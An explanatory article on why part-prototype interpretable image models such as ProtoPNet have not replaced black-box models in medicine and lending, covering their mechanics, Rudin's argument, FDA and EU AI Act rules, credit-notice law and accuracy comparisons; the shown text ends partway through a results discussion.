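# Why part-prototype models have not displaced black-box models in high-stakes practice

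## How part-prototype models work and why they were expected to replace black boxes

Part-prototype models are machine-learning models that classify an input by comparing parts of it with examples learned in training and adding up the similarities. Most of them work on images. Given a photograph of a bird, such a model outputs a species name, the patches of the photograph that matched its learned examples, and the amount each match added to the score. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known one, ProtoPNet (short for prototypical part network), and was presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2019. The same year, *Nature Machine Intelligence* published *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), an essay by Cynthia Rudin, a Duke University computer scientist who helped develop ProtoPNet.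 The essay cited ProtoPNet as evidence that interpretable models could replace opaque ones in medicine, criminal justice and other work where a wrong decision does serious harm.

Researchers took up the idea, but practitioners mostly have not. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, Guo and colleagues, 2025) calls ProtoPNets the "dominant model type" for interpretable computer vision. However, *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes part-prototype models as "not yet widely adopted, and often secondary to black box models".

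### Black boxes, post-hoc explanations and interpretable models

A black-box model is one that makes predictions in a way people cannot follow. Ordinary deep neural networks are the usual example. A diagnostic network can contain millions of weights, and *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) observes that a doctor who examined them would not learn why the network reached its result.

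One response is to leave the network unchanged and use a separate method after training to explain its predictions, which is called post-hoc explanation. For images, the explanation is often a saliency map, a coloured overlay marking the regions that most influenced the output. The alternative is an intrinsically interpretable model, which designers constrain so that people can read its own computation as the explanation.

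Breast screening shows why the difference matters. A radiologist who finds a mass on a mammogram has to decide whether to order a biopsy, and the decision depends heavily on the mass's edge, or margin. A circumscribed margin is clearly defined, an indistinct one is fuzzy, and a spiculated one has spikes running into the surrounding tissue, which is a typical sign of cancer. Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021), in *IAIA-BL*, compare three kinds of computer aid for this decision. A black-box model gives a malignancy score, which they consider nearly useless as a decision aid because radiologists already recommend biopsy for every lesion with more than a 2% chance of being malignant. A saliency map adds a highlighted region, but the radiologist already knows where the mass is and wants to know which of its properties affected the score. Their own system, a descendant of ProtoPNet, compares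 the margin with stored patches of margins whose type is known, computes a score for each margin type, and derives the malignancy score from those margin scores alone. A radiologist who thinks one of the comparisons is unreasonable can discount it.

### The forward pass of ProtoPNet

The forward pass is the computation that turns an input into a prediction. The settings Chen and colleagues used to develop ProtoPNet on photographs of 200 bird species illustrate the steps.

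The image first goes through the backbone, made up of the convolutional layers of a standard image network such as VGG or ResNet, with two small layers added on top. The backbone turns an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell holds a feature vector, a list of numbers that summarises roughly the corresponding part of the image. The developers use cross-validation to choose whether the vectors have 128, 256 or 512 numbers.

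The word "prototype" has a loose meaning in the wider literature on explanation. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti et al., 2018) defines it as an object that is representative of a set of similar instances. In ProtoPNet, a prototype is a vector of the same length as the feature vectors, and it stands for a recurring part, such as the head of one species. There are ten prototypes per class, so 2,000 for the birds. A training step called projection replaces each prototype with the nearest feature vector from a real training image of its class, so the model can display it as a patch of a photograph.

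The model then measures the distance d between every prototype and every cell of the grid, 98,000 distances for one bird picture, and converts each distance into a similarity:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here ε is a small positive constant that keeps the fraction finite when the distance is zero. At a large distance the fraction approaches 1 and its logarithm approaches 0, so a poor match contributes almost nothing, and no similarity is negative. For each prototype, the model keeps only the highest of its 49 similarities, which measures how strongly the part is present somewhere in the image. The map of 49 values, enlarged to the size of the photograph, is the heatmap that users see. Later critics dispute how well this heatmap marks the region that produced the score. In one published example, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scores 3.954 on a prototype of that species'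 head and 1.447 on a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head.

The final, linear layer multiplies the 2,000 similarities by 2,000 weights for each species and adds up the products. A softmax function turns the 200 totals into probabilities.

Descriptions of this last layer disagree about the signs of its weights. Elhadri and colleagues write that ProtoPNet's weights are "constrained to be positive numbers", but the original paper contains no such constraint. Chen and colleagues start with a weight of 1 between a prototype and its own class and −0.5 between a prototype and every other class, so a resemblance to a cardinal's crest lowers the score for sparrow. In the final stage of training, they push the other-class weights towards zero with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the absolute size of each weight. Their stated aim is to make the model rely less on reasoning of the form "it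 is this because it is not that". *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) gives the same starting values and the same purpose for the penalty. A later model, PIP-Net, does have a strictly positive last layer, as one of the survey's own tables shows.

Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, counted the elements in a complete explanation of one bird prediction. The evidence for and against a species comprises 4,000 elements (2,000 similarities and 2,000 weights), and the evidence in favour alone comprises 20. They replaced the linear layer with a plain sum over each class's own prototypes, which reduces the explanation to ten elements. A display of just the ten matches for the winning species fully accounts for the original ProtoPNet's score only if training has driven the other-class weights to zero, because small weights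 on the other 1,990 prototypes can add up.

### A prediction worked by hand

Suppose a small model sorts breast masses into two classes, spiculated and circumscribed, with two prototypes for each. Its backbone produces a two-by-two grid of cells. Let ε be 0.0001. The distances below are invented.

| Prototype | Distances to the four cells | Smallest distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiculated A | 1.5, 0.2, 1.8, 2.1 | 0.2 | 3.26 |
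| Spiculated B | 1.2, 0.9, 0.5, 1.7 | 0.5 | 1.61 |
| Circumscribed A | 1.0, 1.9, 2.2, 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.69 |
| Circumscribed B | 2.3, 2.6, 2.4, 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.22 |

The smallest distance for the prototype Spiculated A is 0.2, so d² is 0.04 and the similarity is log(1.04 / 0.0401), or 3.26. The same calculation gives the other rows.

If training has pushed the other-class weights to zero and left the own-class weights at 1, the spiculated score is 3.26 + 1.61, or about 4.87. The circumscribed score is 0.69 + 0.22, or about 0.92 when the unrounded similarities are added. Softmax gives "spiculated" a probability of 98%. If the other-class weights are still at their starting value of −0.5, each class's score also loses half the sum of the other class's similarities. The scores become 4.41 and −1.52, and the probability rises to 99.7%. Both calculations favor "spiculated", but the second also counts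 similarity to one class's prototypes as evidence against the other class.

The user would read something like this: "This mass is probably spiculated, because its upper right edge closely resembles the spikes in training image A (3.26 points) and its lower left edge partly resembles those in training image B (1.61 points)."

Close matches dominate such totals. Halving the distance to Spiculated A, from 0.2 to 0.1, would raise its similarity by 1.35 points, while halving the distance to Circumscribed B, from 2.0 to 1.0, would add only 0.47.

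Given the distances, a person can check the rest of the calculation with a pocket calculator. But the backbone that produces the feature vectors is still a deep neural network, and a distance of 0.2 between two vectors does not show whether the patches share spikes, brightness or the grain of a particular scanner. Elhadri and colleagues give three reasons people consider ProtoPNet interpretable: the last layer is a simple linear model, the decision rests solely on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The architecture guarantees the first two, but the third has to be checked for each trained model. In *Deep Prototype Learning*, a survey of medical imaging, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) similarly write that comparison with prototypes does not by itself make a model more interpretable than a linear classifier.

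### Rudin's case for replacing black boxes

Rudin begins by arguing that every post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the original model's computation completely would be the original model, and nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user cannot know which cases those are.

A separate explanatory model could match every prediction of the original model and still give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin's example is a model that uses age and criminal history to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both correlate with race in the data, so an explanatory model could reproduce the predictions from race, wrongly suggesting that the original used it. Saliency maps highlight a region but don't show what the network does with it. Rudin prints two maps of one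 photograph of a dog that look essentially the same, although one shows the evidence that it is a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it is a transverse flute.

Hatherley and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations are approximations but deny that this makes them worthless. They note that human experts often give reasons that do not match the process behind their judgement, and people rely on experts anyway. They cite an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions on chest X-rays when they had saliency overlays than when they had only the black box's output. They also cite studies in which post-hoc explanations left people more inclined to accept a machine's errors or made the joint performance of person and machine worse. Rudin's logical point still holds, but it shows only that a post-hoc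 explanation is imperfect, which is not enough to support the essay's conclusion. Only experiments can settle whether a doctor decides better with an imperfect explanation or with an interpretable model.

Rudin also argues that a model does not have to be opaque to be as accurate as possible, though many researchers assume it does. Her leading example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending from more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS produced three if-then rules based on age, sex and the number of earlier offences, and their error rates were similar to those of COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. (Rudin counts secret models as black boxes too, and by her account COMPAS would probably be readable if its owner published it.) She also cites her own work predicting failures in New York City's power grid, where the algorithms differed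 by at most 1% on a fixed dataset and the larger gains came from interpreting the results and then finding and correcting faults in the data.

Rudin offers a general reason to expect more such cases. A finite dataset usually allows many different models of nearly equal accuracy, called the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a model that people can understand. Rudin presents this as a theory and says that such models may be hard to find. It is a good reason to look for one before buying a black box, but it doesn't guarantee that the search will succeed.

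Nearly all of this evidence comes from tables of data with meaningful columns, such as age or number of arrests. Medical images are made of pixels, and Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has brought major gains for this kind of data and that interpretability is much harder to define there. For images, she relies on prototype networks, which she reports are about as accurate as the black boxes they derive from but harder to train. Chen and colleagues had found that accuracy fell by at most 3.5 percentage points when classifying birds, and by a similar amount when classifying car models. This result was promising, but it was weak evidence for what to expect in radiology, where images are larger, datasets are smaller, and experts often disagree about which features matter.

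Rudin's own medical example supports explainable models as well as interpretable ones. Zech and colleagues found that a network reading chest X-rays had picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which indicates the type of X-ray machine. Such a feature is a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but has no bearing on the disease. Rudin writes that an interpretable model would have revealed the problem, but she adds that "even an explainable model" would have done so.

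Rudin did not expect interpretable models to replace black boxes on merit alone. A company that charges for each prediction has no obvious way to earn money from three published rules, and interpretable models take more computation and expert time to build. She therefore proposed a mandate that would forbid deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model with the same performance exists. A weaker version would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

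### What the survey of the field measures

Elhadri and colleagues set out to discover why part-prototype models had not become a serious alternative to black-box models. They used Semantic Scholar to collect every paper that cites the original ProtoPNet paper. They kept those that concern part-prototype models and appeared in one of 17 leading venues, mostly general conferences and journals on machine learning and computer vision, and excluded workshop papers. The first version of their survey kept 45 of 1,032 papers. The revised version, based on a search in January 2026, kept 53 of 1,395. Of those 53, 45 present methods, three are analyses and five are surveys, and 42 of the 53 deal with images.

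From the problems that the papers' own authors mention, they built a taxonomy with four groups:

- **Prototypes.** Models learn too many of them, including duplicates, and people often cannot tell what a prototype stands for or why a patch matches it.
- **Methodology.** Theory is thin, training is slow and sensitive to settings, predictive performance lags behind black boxes, and researchers have no agreed way to evaluate the explanations.
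- **Generalization.** Most models assign a single label to a small image. Many backbones expect 224 by 224 pixels, while a mammogram has millions of pixels and a digitised tissue slide can have billions.
- **Safety and use in practice.** The models can learn shortcuts, inherit bias from their training data and fall to deliberate attacks, and they lack convenient interfaces for the people who would use them.

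Elhadri and colleagues found remedies for problems in the first three groups in several of the collected papers, but none for problems of safety and use in practice. That gap is informative, but the taxonomy can explain only so much because it gathers the difficulties that researchers see in their own models, and no hospital or bank took part. The phrase "often secondary to black box models" is also weakly supported. Its only reference is Rudin's essay, which came out when ProtoPNet was new and so cannot be evidence of what happened to it afterwards.

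The number of papers per year in the survey rose until 2023 and then fell in both 2024 and 2025. Elhadri and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, most of which concern how they counted papers. Four of the five surveys in the collection date from 2023, which raises the peak. Their search missed papers on part-prototype models that do not cite ProtoPNet, and Semantic Scholar sometimes records the wrong venue. They also suggest that the decline may be real, because the open problems are complex and nobody has set out a clear direction for solving them.

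In medical imaging, by contrast, the number of studies using prototypes is rising. Le and colleagues found 42 in 2023, 79 in 2024 and 129 in 2025. But they count any method that trains with explicit reference examples, including many that outline organs or tumours from a few labelled scans and never show anyone a prototype. They examined 101 of their 486 studies closely, and only 26 of those explain a prediction through matching parts or similar cases. Medical researchers are increasingly using prototypes, largely to get by with fewer labelled images, while general machine-learning venues are publishing fewer papers on the models that were supposed to make black boxes unnecessary.

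## Which models are in use in high-stakes work and what the rules require

Medicine has the best public record of the AI systems that companies may sell for high-stakes decisions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, publishes a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 entries through June 2026. The FDA added 18 in 2016 and 335 in 2025. Radiology accounts for 76% of the total.

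The list contains fewer products than entries, because each separately authorised version has its own entry. When Alshahrani grouped the entries by maker and name, 1,195 devices remained. About a quarter of the entries are ultrasound machines, CT scanners and other imaging equipment with AI built in. An entry shows only that a company may sell a device, not how many hospitals use it.

Public records identify no part-prototype model among these devices, and none in routine use in a hospital, bank or court. But the records are too vague to rule one out. The FDA posts a short summary of most devices it clears, and these summaries describe the underlying model in broad terms. Lee, Jay and colleagues (2026), in *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery*, read the documents for 70 devices. For devices cleared between 2017 and 2019, 68.9% of the documents did not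 explicitly mention AI. That share fell to 1.8% for 2022 to 2024, when 57.3% reported the use of deep learning. ProtoPNet also counts as deep learning, since it uses the same kind of backbone as a black-box model. A part-prototype model could therefore be on the list under that label, although a company whose device could show the reasons for its outputs would presumably advertise this.

European records are no more helpful. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (2024) examined what makers had published about 14 radiology products with the CE mark, which allows sale in the European Union. Most makers did not say how they had collected their training data, and four products had no published validation results.

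The research literature is much larger than one would expect from this record. Le and colleagues surveyed 486 studies, of which 234 classify images and 200 segment them, outlining organs or lesions. Most of this work would not give hospitals an interpretable device even if every method reached the market. Le and colleagues closely examined 27 segmentation studies, none of which explains its output through prototypes and seven of which discard the prototypes after training.

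The figure of 26 studies offering part- or case-based explanations is an undercount. For classification and segmentation, Le and colleagues closely examined only studies that changed the prototype method itself. They left out studies that applied an existing design such as ProtoPNet to a new organ or dataset, and those tested only on private data. A hospital's study of ProtoPNet on its own scans would be excluded on both grounds, although it would be among the closest to clinical use. Of the 26 studies, only four tested whether the explanations were faithful.

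### What a company has to show to sell a device

Le and colleagues write that the opacity of black-box models complicates regulatory approval. Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, say that opacity may remain a major barrier to clinical adoption. It may well discourage doctors from using these models, but there is little sign in the FDA's record that it keeps devices off the market.

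The main reason is that most devices go through a procedure called 510(k), in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. Alshahrani found that 96.2% of the entries took this route. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk goes through a different procedure, De Novo, and can then serve as a predicate for others. Of the 40 AI devices that took the De Novo route, 22 opened product categories in which the FDA later cleared 181 more. If the first device in a category is a black box, later devices have to show substantial equivalence to a black box. The maker of a part-prototype model could also use 510(k), but would get no obvious credit for a model that gives reasons people can read.

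The published evidence behind these decisions is often limited. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) covers the decision summaries of 691 devices cleared up to July 2023. Of these summaries, 323 (46.7%) gave no study design, and six of the other 368 described a randomised trial. More than half of all the summaries left out the sample size. Only 24% reported sensitivity, the share of true cases that a device catches, and three devices had results on patient outcomes.

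Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of all 1,357 AI medical devices authorised by early December 2025 and linked 34 of them to a registered trial. Three of the trials measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to carry on daily life. They linked three of the 1,059 radiology devices to a trial.

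Their method probably misses some evidence. They found the registrations through identifiers on the FDA's summary pages, so they could have missed trials that began after clearance. But even if the true number were ten times as high, three quarters of the devices would have no registered trial. Companies may also have given the FDA more than the public summaries contain, but a hospital choosing between products cannot see that material, so it has little published evidence for comparing a black box with anything else.

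### A black box with trial evidence

Breast screening in Sweden is an exception. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., January 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 women. For half of them, radiologists used Transpara, a commercial deep-learning program that gives each examination a risk score and marks suspicious spots. Two radiologists read the examinations with the highest scores, and one radiologist read each of the rest. For the other half of the women, two radiologists read every examination without AI, which is the usual practice in Europe.

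Radiologists using the program found 80.5% of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds, were 12% less common with the program. The trial was designed to test whether screening with AI was no worse on this measure, and it established that, though the 12% difference could be due to chance. In interim results, the program had cut the reading workload by 44%.

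Transpara's score and marks do not show a radiologist which properties of a mass raised the score. Barnett and colleagues built IAIA-BL to provide that information, and they argue that a malignancy score alone is nearly useless to someone deciding on a biopsy. In Sweden, Transpara instead helped decide how many radiologists should read each examination and where they should look first, which a program can do well without giving reasons.

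The trial compared AI-supported reading with ordinary reading, so it cannot show whether an interpretable program would have done as well. No part-prototype model is known to have gone through a comparable test. Transpara did not need the trial to reach the market, because the FDA had first cleared a version of it in 2018, but the trial's results gave health services a reason to use it.

### When an explanation matters to the FDA

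US law does reward some software for explaining itself. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed certain programs from the legal definition of a medical device, and their makers can sell them without FDA review. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the guidance in force since 29 January, sets out four conditions that a program must meet:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and sensors.
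2. It works with medical information about a patient or with general medical information, such as treatment guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional with recommendations and does not direct the decision.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

The fourth condition, which seems to strongly encourage interpretable models, has no effect on medical imaging, because a program that reads scans fails the first condition regardless of what it shows the radiologist. The FDA's examples of programs that fail the first condition include those that detect abnormal structures or measure a suspected nodule. *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States* classified 57.5% of 1,357 FDA listings as interpreting images or signals. Better explanations would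 not change the legal status of any of these devices.

At a public briefing in March 2026, recorded in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), FDA staff described a program that takes a radiologist's written findings and drafts a summary with a diagnostic recommendation. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements on this program, provided that only one recommendation is clinically appropriate. If the same program derives the findings from the image itself, it is a regulated device. By this rule, a program that receives the words "spiculated margin" from a radiologist may avoid review, while IAIA-BL, which recognises the margin itself and displays the comparison, may be subject to it.

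Black boxes can also meet the fourth condition. The guidance recommends that makers describe in plain language the data, the validation results and the general approach, which may be an AI technique. It also says professionals will understand a recommendation more easily if they can see how the logic was applied to the patient, for instance through comparison with a reference database. Prototypes offer something close to this, but the guidance only recommends it, and makers may choose another method. Asked about large language models, which are black boxes, FDA staff replied that such software may qualify if it sufficiently enables independent review.

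Software for urgent decisions is excluded, however clear its explanation, because the professional has no time to examine it. A program that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble from blood pressure, smoking and similar facts can avoid enforcement, while one that predicts an event within the next 24 hours cannot. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the FDA still has not said when a decision counts as time-critical.

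For devices that do need authorisation, the FDA treats transparency mainly as a matter of reporting. In 2024 it issued principles with the Canadian and British regulators that define transparency as clear communication of a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. The FDA's guidance on AI-enabled devices has been in draft since January 2025, and the final version is on the agency's B-list of documents to publish if resources permit. A company can follow both the principles and the draft guidance with a black-box model, with or without post-hoc explanations.

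### What the EU AI Act asks for

The European Union's AI Act goes further, though it does not prescribe a type of model either. Article 13 requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, interpret its output correctly and override it. The article mentions available "interpretation tools and methods" as an aid, which leaves room for post-hoc explanations.

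Under Article 86, someone who suffers a significant adverse decision based on a high-risk system has the right to ask the organisation that made the decision to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring, hiring, policing and systems meant to influence elections. Most diagnostic software counts as high-risk because it falls under EU product-safety law rather than Annex III, so patients generally cannot use Article 86 to learn why a program flagged their scan.

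A bank could answer an Article 86 request with a post-hoc list of the factors that weighed most. The article does not specify how closely such a list must match the model's actual computation. A 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice on the older data-protection law, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, gives some idea of what may be enough. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complicated formula was not enough. It suggested that telling her how different personal data would have changed the result might suffice. A company can work that out for any black box by changing the inputs and rerunning the model.

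Articles 13 and 14 cannot have influenced purchases much so far, because they do not yet apply to most high-risk systems. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### Reasons for refusing credit

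US lending law comes closest to requiring a faithful explanation. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that rejects an applicant must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. The official commentary requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the age of a car counted against a loan application, the lender must say so, even if the applicant would not see the connection.

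This is a problem for post-hoc explanations. Suppose a model rejects someone mainly because of a short credit history, but the explanation method attributes the result to high card balances. Even if the refusal is sound, the notice is false, and it misleads an applicant who pays off the cards in response. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers the regulation, wrote in a 2022 circular that post-hoc methods only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models.

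A black box can still comply if the lender can carry out that check. The notice has to name the factors but does not have to explain how or why they counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. Lenders mostly work with tables of named facts, for which they already have simpler interpretable models. The strictest of these rules therefore applies to lending, where part-prototype models are of little use because they mostly compare pieces of images.

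### Validation or explanation

These rules leave open whether doctors should want explanations at all. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, argue that doctors should instead rely on thorough validation when making decisions about individual patients. Like Rudin, they point out that a heatmap does not show what the network found in the highlighted region. The doctor has to guess, and tends to assume that the network detected what a doctor would have seen. Such an explanation can make a wrong prediction more convincing. Doctors already prescribe medicines whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work, and the three authors want AI to meet the same standard. They still think explanations can help developers look for faults across many cases.

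They mainly criticize post-hoc explanation, but part-prototype models have a similar problem, since a match between two patches does not show what the patches have in common. IAIA-BL partly addresses this by assigning a margin type to each prototype, which the original ProtoPNet does not do.

Rudin's essay predates this criticism but contains an answer to it. Rudin holds that companies profit from opaque models while other people suffer the consequences of the errors. During the California wildfires of 2018, a proprietary air-quality model that Google was using rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities while people were finding ash on their cars. Users had no way to check the calculation. In Rudin's view, such a market will keep supplying black boxes even where an interpretable model would do equally well, so the number of black boxes on sale is weak evidence of their merits.

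According to Abulibdeh and colleagues, investors value young health-AI companies largely by regulatory milestones such as FDA clearance, and insurers' payment policies cover cleared devices whether or not anyone has shown that they benefit patients. A prospective trial costs money and may fail. If this account is right, companies have as little reason to pay for the validation that Ghassemi and her co-authors want as for the interpretability that Rudin wants. However, the account rests on earlier literature and on the scarcity of trials, and Abulibdeh and colleagues did not measure how much each incentive contributes.

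Rudin's commercial argument is also weaker for part-prototype models than for the three rules of CORELS, which anyone can use without paying. A company could still profit from selling a part-prototype model, because it could show customers the matching patches while keeping the backbone's millions of weights and nearly all of the training images secret. The profit motive may explain why companies do not give models away, but it does not explain why no company is known to sell a part-prototype model.

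People who would use or encounter such systems want both validation and explanation. *Is accuracy enough?* (Dunker, Bergsjø et al., 2026) surveyed 64 staff and 129 patients of Norwegian clinics that test nerve and brain function. In written comments, both groups often tied their trust to documented clinical performance and representative training data, and they also wanted to understand how a system reaches its conclusions. Only 8% of the staff and 11% of the patients trusted commercial suppliers to handle health data properly when training AI. Only 11% of the invited patients replied, and stated preferences do not show what a hospital will buy, but the answers give no sign that good accuracy figures would remove the wish for an explanation.

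### Point scores as a test of both arguments

Some interpretable models have been in everyday use for decades. Doctors use a score called CHA₂DS₂-VASc to estimate the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives two points each for being 75 or older and for an earlier stroke, and one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes, blood vessel disease, being 65 to 74 and being female. A 76-year-old woman with high blood pressure and diabetes scores 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5, which her doctor can work out without a computer.

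Medical societies built the score into their treatment guidelines despite its modest accuracy. In *Refining clinical risk stratification for predicting stroke and thromboembolism in atrial fibrillation*, Lip and colleagues (2010) tested it on 1,084 patients and reported a c-statistic of 0.606. This is the probability that a patient who goes on to have a stroke or another dangerous clot has a higher score than one who does not, and chance would give 0.5. The societies can also revise the score because every point is visible. In 2024 the European Society of Cardiology recommended a version without the point for being female. This change lowers the example patient's score to 4, still above the threshold of 2 at which the society recommends anticoagulant drugs.

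This history fits part of each side's argument. Doctors had reasons beyond readability to adopt the score, in line with Ghassemi and her co-authors, since researchers tested it on many groups of patients and trials had shown that anticoagulants prevent strokes. A readable model also became standard in a field where nobody needed to sell it, which fits Rudin's argument. Researchers published it for free, and professional bodies spread it.

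The link between readability and profit is less clear in lending. Lenders have long used scorecards that assign points to facts such as payment history and add them up. The commentary to Regulation B suggests finding the reasons for a refusal in such a system by identifying the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average. FICO has built a large business on the best-known US credit score, even though it publishes the rough weight of each category of information, such as 35% for payment history. It keeps the formula itself secret.

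Point scores have three advantages over a part-prototype model for mammograms. Their inputs, such as age or a missed payment, have a meaning before the model uses them. Many clinical scores can also avoid FDA device review, because they use facts the doctor already has and leave the doctor time to check the sum. Finally, doctors can follow a guideline for what to do at each total, but there is no guideline for what to do when a patch of a mammogram scores 3.26 for similarity to a training image.

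## How large the accuracy gap is

Doctors accepted CHA₂DS₂-VASc although it ranks patients by risk only modestly well. A hospital choosing software to read scans has less reason to accept lower accuracy, because black-box models are already accurate on images and an interpretable model that misses more disease would be hard to defend. In the two main comparisons from 2026, both on ordinary photographs, part-prototype models score from three percentage points below to twelve points above the same network without prototypes. Much of that spread seems to depend on how well the researchers trained the network without prototypes. Medical comparisons are scarcer, and most are too small or too loosely matched to establish the size of the gap.

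### Why a prototype layer could cost accuracy

ProtoPNet keeps only the highest similarity for each prototype, which discards information. If one chest X-ray shows a single nodule and another shows three equally clear ones, a nodule prototype gives both the same score, so the last layer cannot use the number of nodules.

The sum of prototype scores does not reflect how the parts are arranged. For example, the tip of a breathing tube should sit above the point where the windpipe divides. One prototype could match the tip and another the division, but both would match just as well if the tube were too low, so the sum would be the same. A sum also cannot represent a condition, such as a finding that matters only when a second one is present.

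Ordinary image networks have a milder version of the same limits. ResNet-50, a standard black box, averages its feature vectors over the whole grid, and a linear layer turns the average into class scores. Averaging also discards positions, but the average rises when a feature appears in more cells, so it carries some information about how many times the feature appears and how much of the image it covers. ResNet-50 also keeps all 2,048 numbers in each vector, while ProtoPNet compresses each vector to 512 or fewer before comparing it with prototypes.

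The backbone can partly compensate for this. Each feature vector draws on a larger area than its own cell, so training can make one vector represent "several nodules close together" or "tube tip too low". That would recover accuracy, but the user would see only a small patch and not know that the score also depended on the area around it. Designers of medical models have also relaxed the rule of keeping only the best match. IAIA-BL averages several of the highest similarities, as Le and colleagues note, so a broad area of matching tissue can raise the score more than a single matching cell can.

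*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) measured how the maximum alone affects accuracy by using it in place of the averaging step in ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network introduced in 2022. Accuracy fell by 4.6 points on bird species, 12.1 points on car models, and 1.2 to 2.2 points on dog breeds, pets and flowers.

But the complete model, OPAL, also keeps only the maximum, and it beats the unmodified network on all five datasets. It gives each class its own fixed prototypes and makes all the prototypes compete for each cell of the grid. The accuracy lost by taking a maximum can therefore be avoided, at least on these photographs. Accuracy also depends on the number of prototypes. With one per class, OPAL averaged 1.04 points below the unmodified network, while versions with three, five and ten averaged 1.25 points above it.

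### Results on shared backbones

Chen and colleagues reported an accuracy drop of up to 3.5 points for ProtoPNet on birds, but that figure is now mainly of historical interest. Several later designs have passed ProtoPNet's published accuracy on both birds and cars, which Carretero and colleagues quote as 79.2% and 86.1%.

Many of those designs did badly on datasets other than birds and cars. Carretero and colleagues list accuracies for eight earlier part-prototype models and a ConvNeXt-Tiny black box. ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree, scored 17.5% on flowers, 78.1 points below the black box, and 58.9% on dog breeds, 26.4 points below. ProtoPool, which shares prototypes between classes, was 13.6 points below the black box on dogs and 10.2 below on pets. ProtoPNet was 10.1 points below on pets. PIP-Net did better, scoring 1.0 point above the black box on pets and 4.5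 below on dogs.

Prototypes account for only part of these losses. ProtoPNet's 79.2% on birds dates from 2019, three years before ConvNeXt, so the five-point deficit in that column reflects both the prototype layer and an older backbone. Isolating the effect of prototypes requires training the same backbone with and without them.

*ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, which most part-prototype models had never handled well. ProtoQuant adds prototypes to a trained network without changing its weights. The table compares its accuracy with that of the original network. The last column, calculated from the other figures, shows how many more mistakes the prototype version makes.

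| Backbone | Black box | ProtoQuant | Difference in points | Increase in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.85% | 77.86% | −2.99 | 16% |
| ConvNeXt-Large | 84.14% | 82.87% | −1.27 | 8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.70% | 80.13% | −0.57 | 3% |

The third backbone is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Its baseline accuracy is slightly low because Janusz and colleagues retrained it to average over its patches, as ProtoQuant requires. The standard version scores 81.07%, and using it as the baseline widens the gap to 0.94 points.

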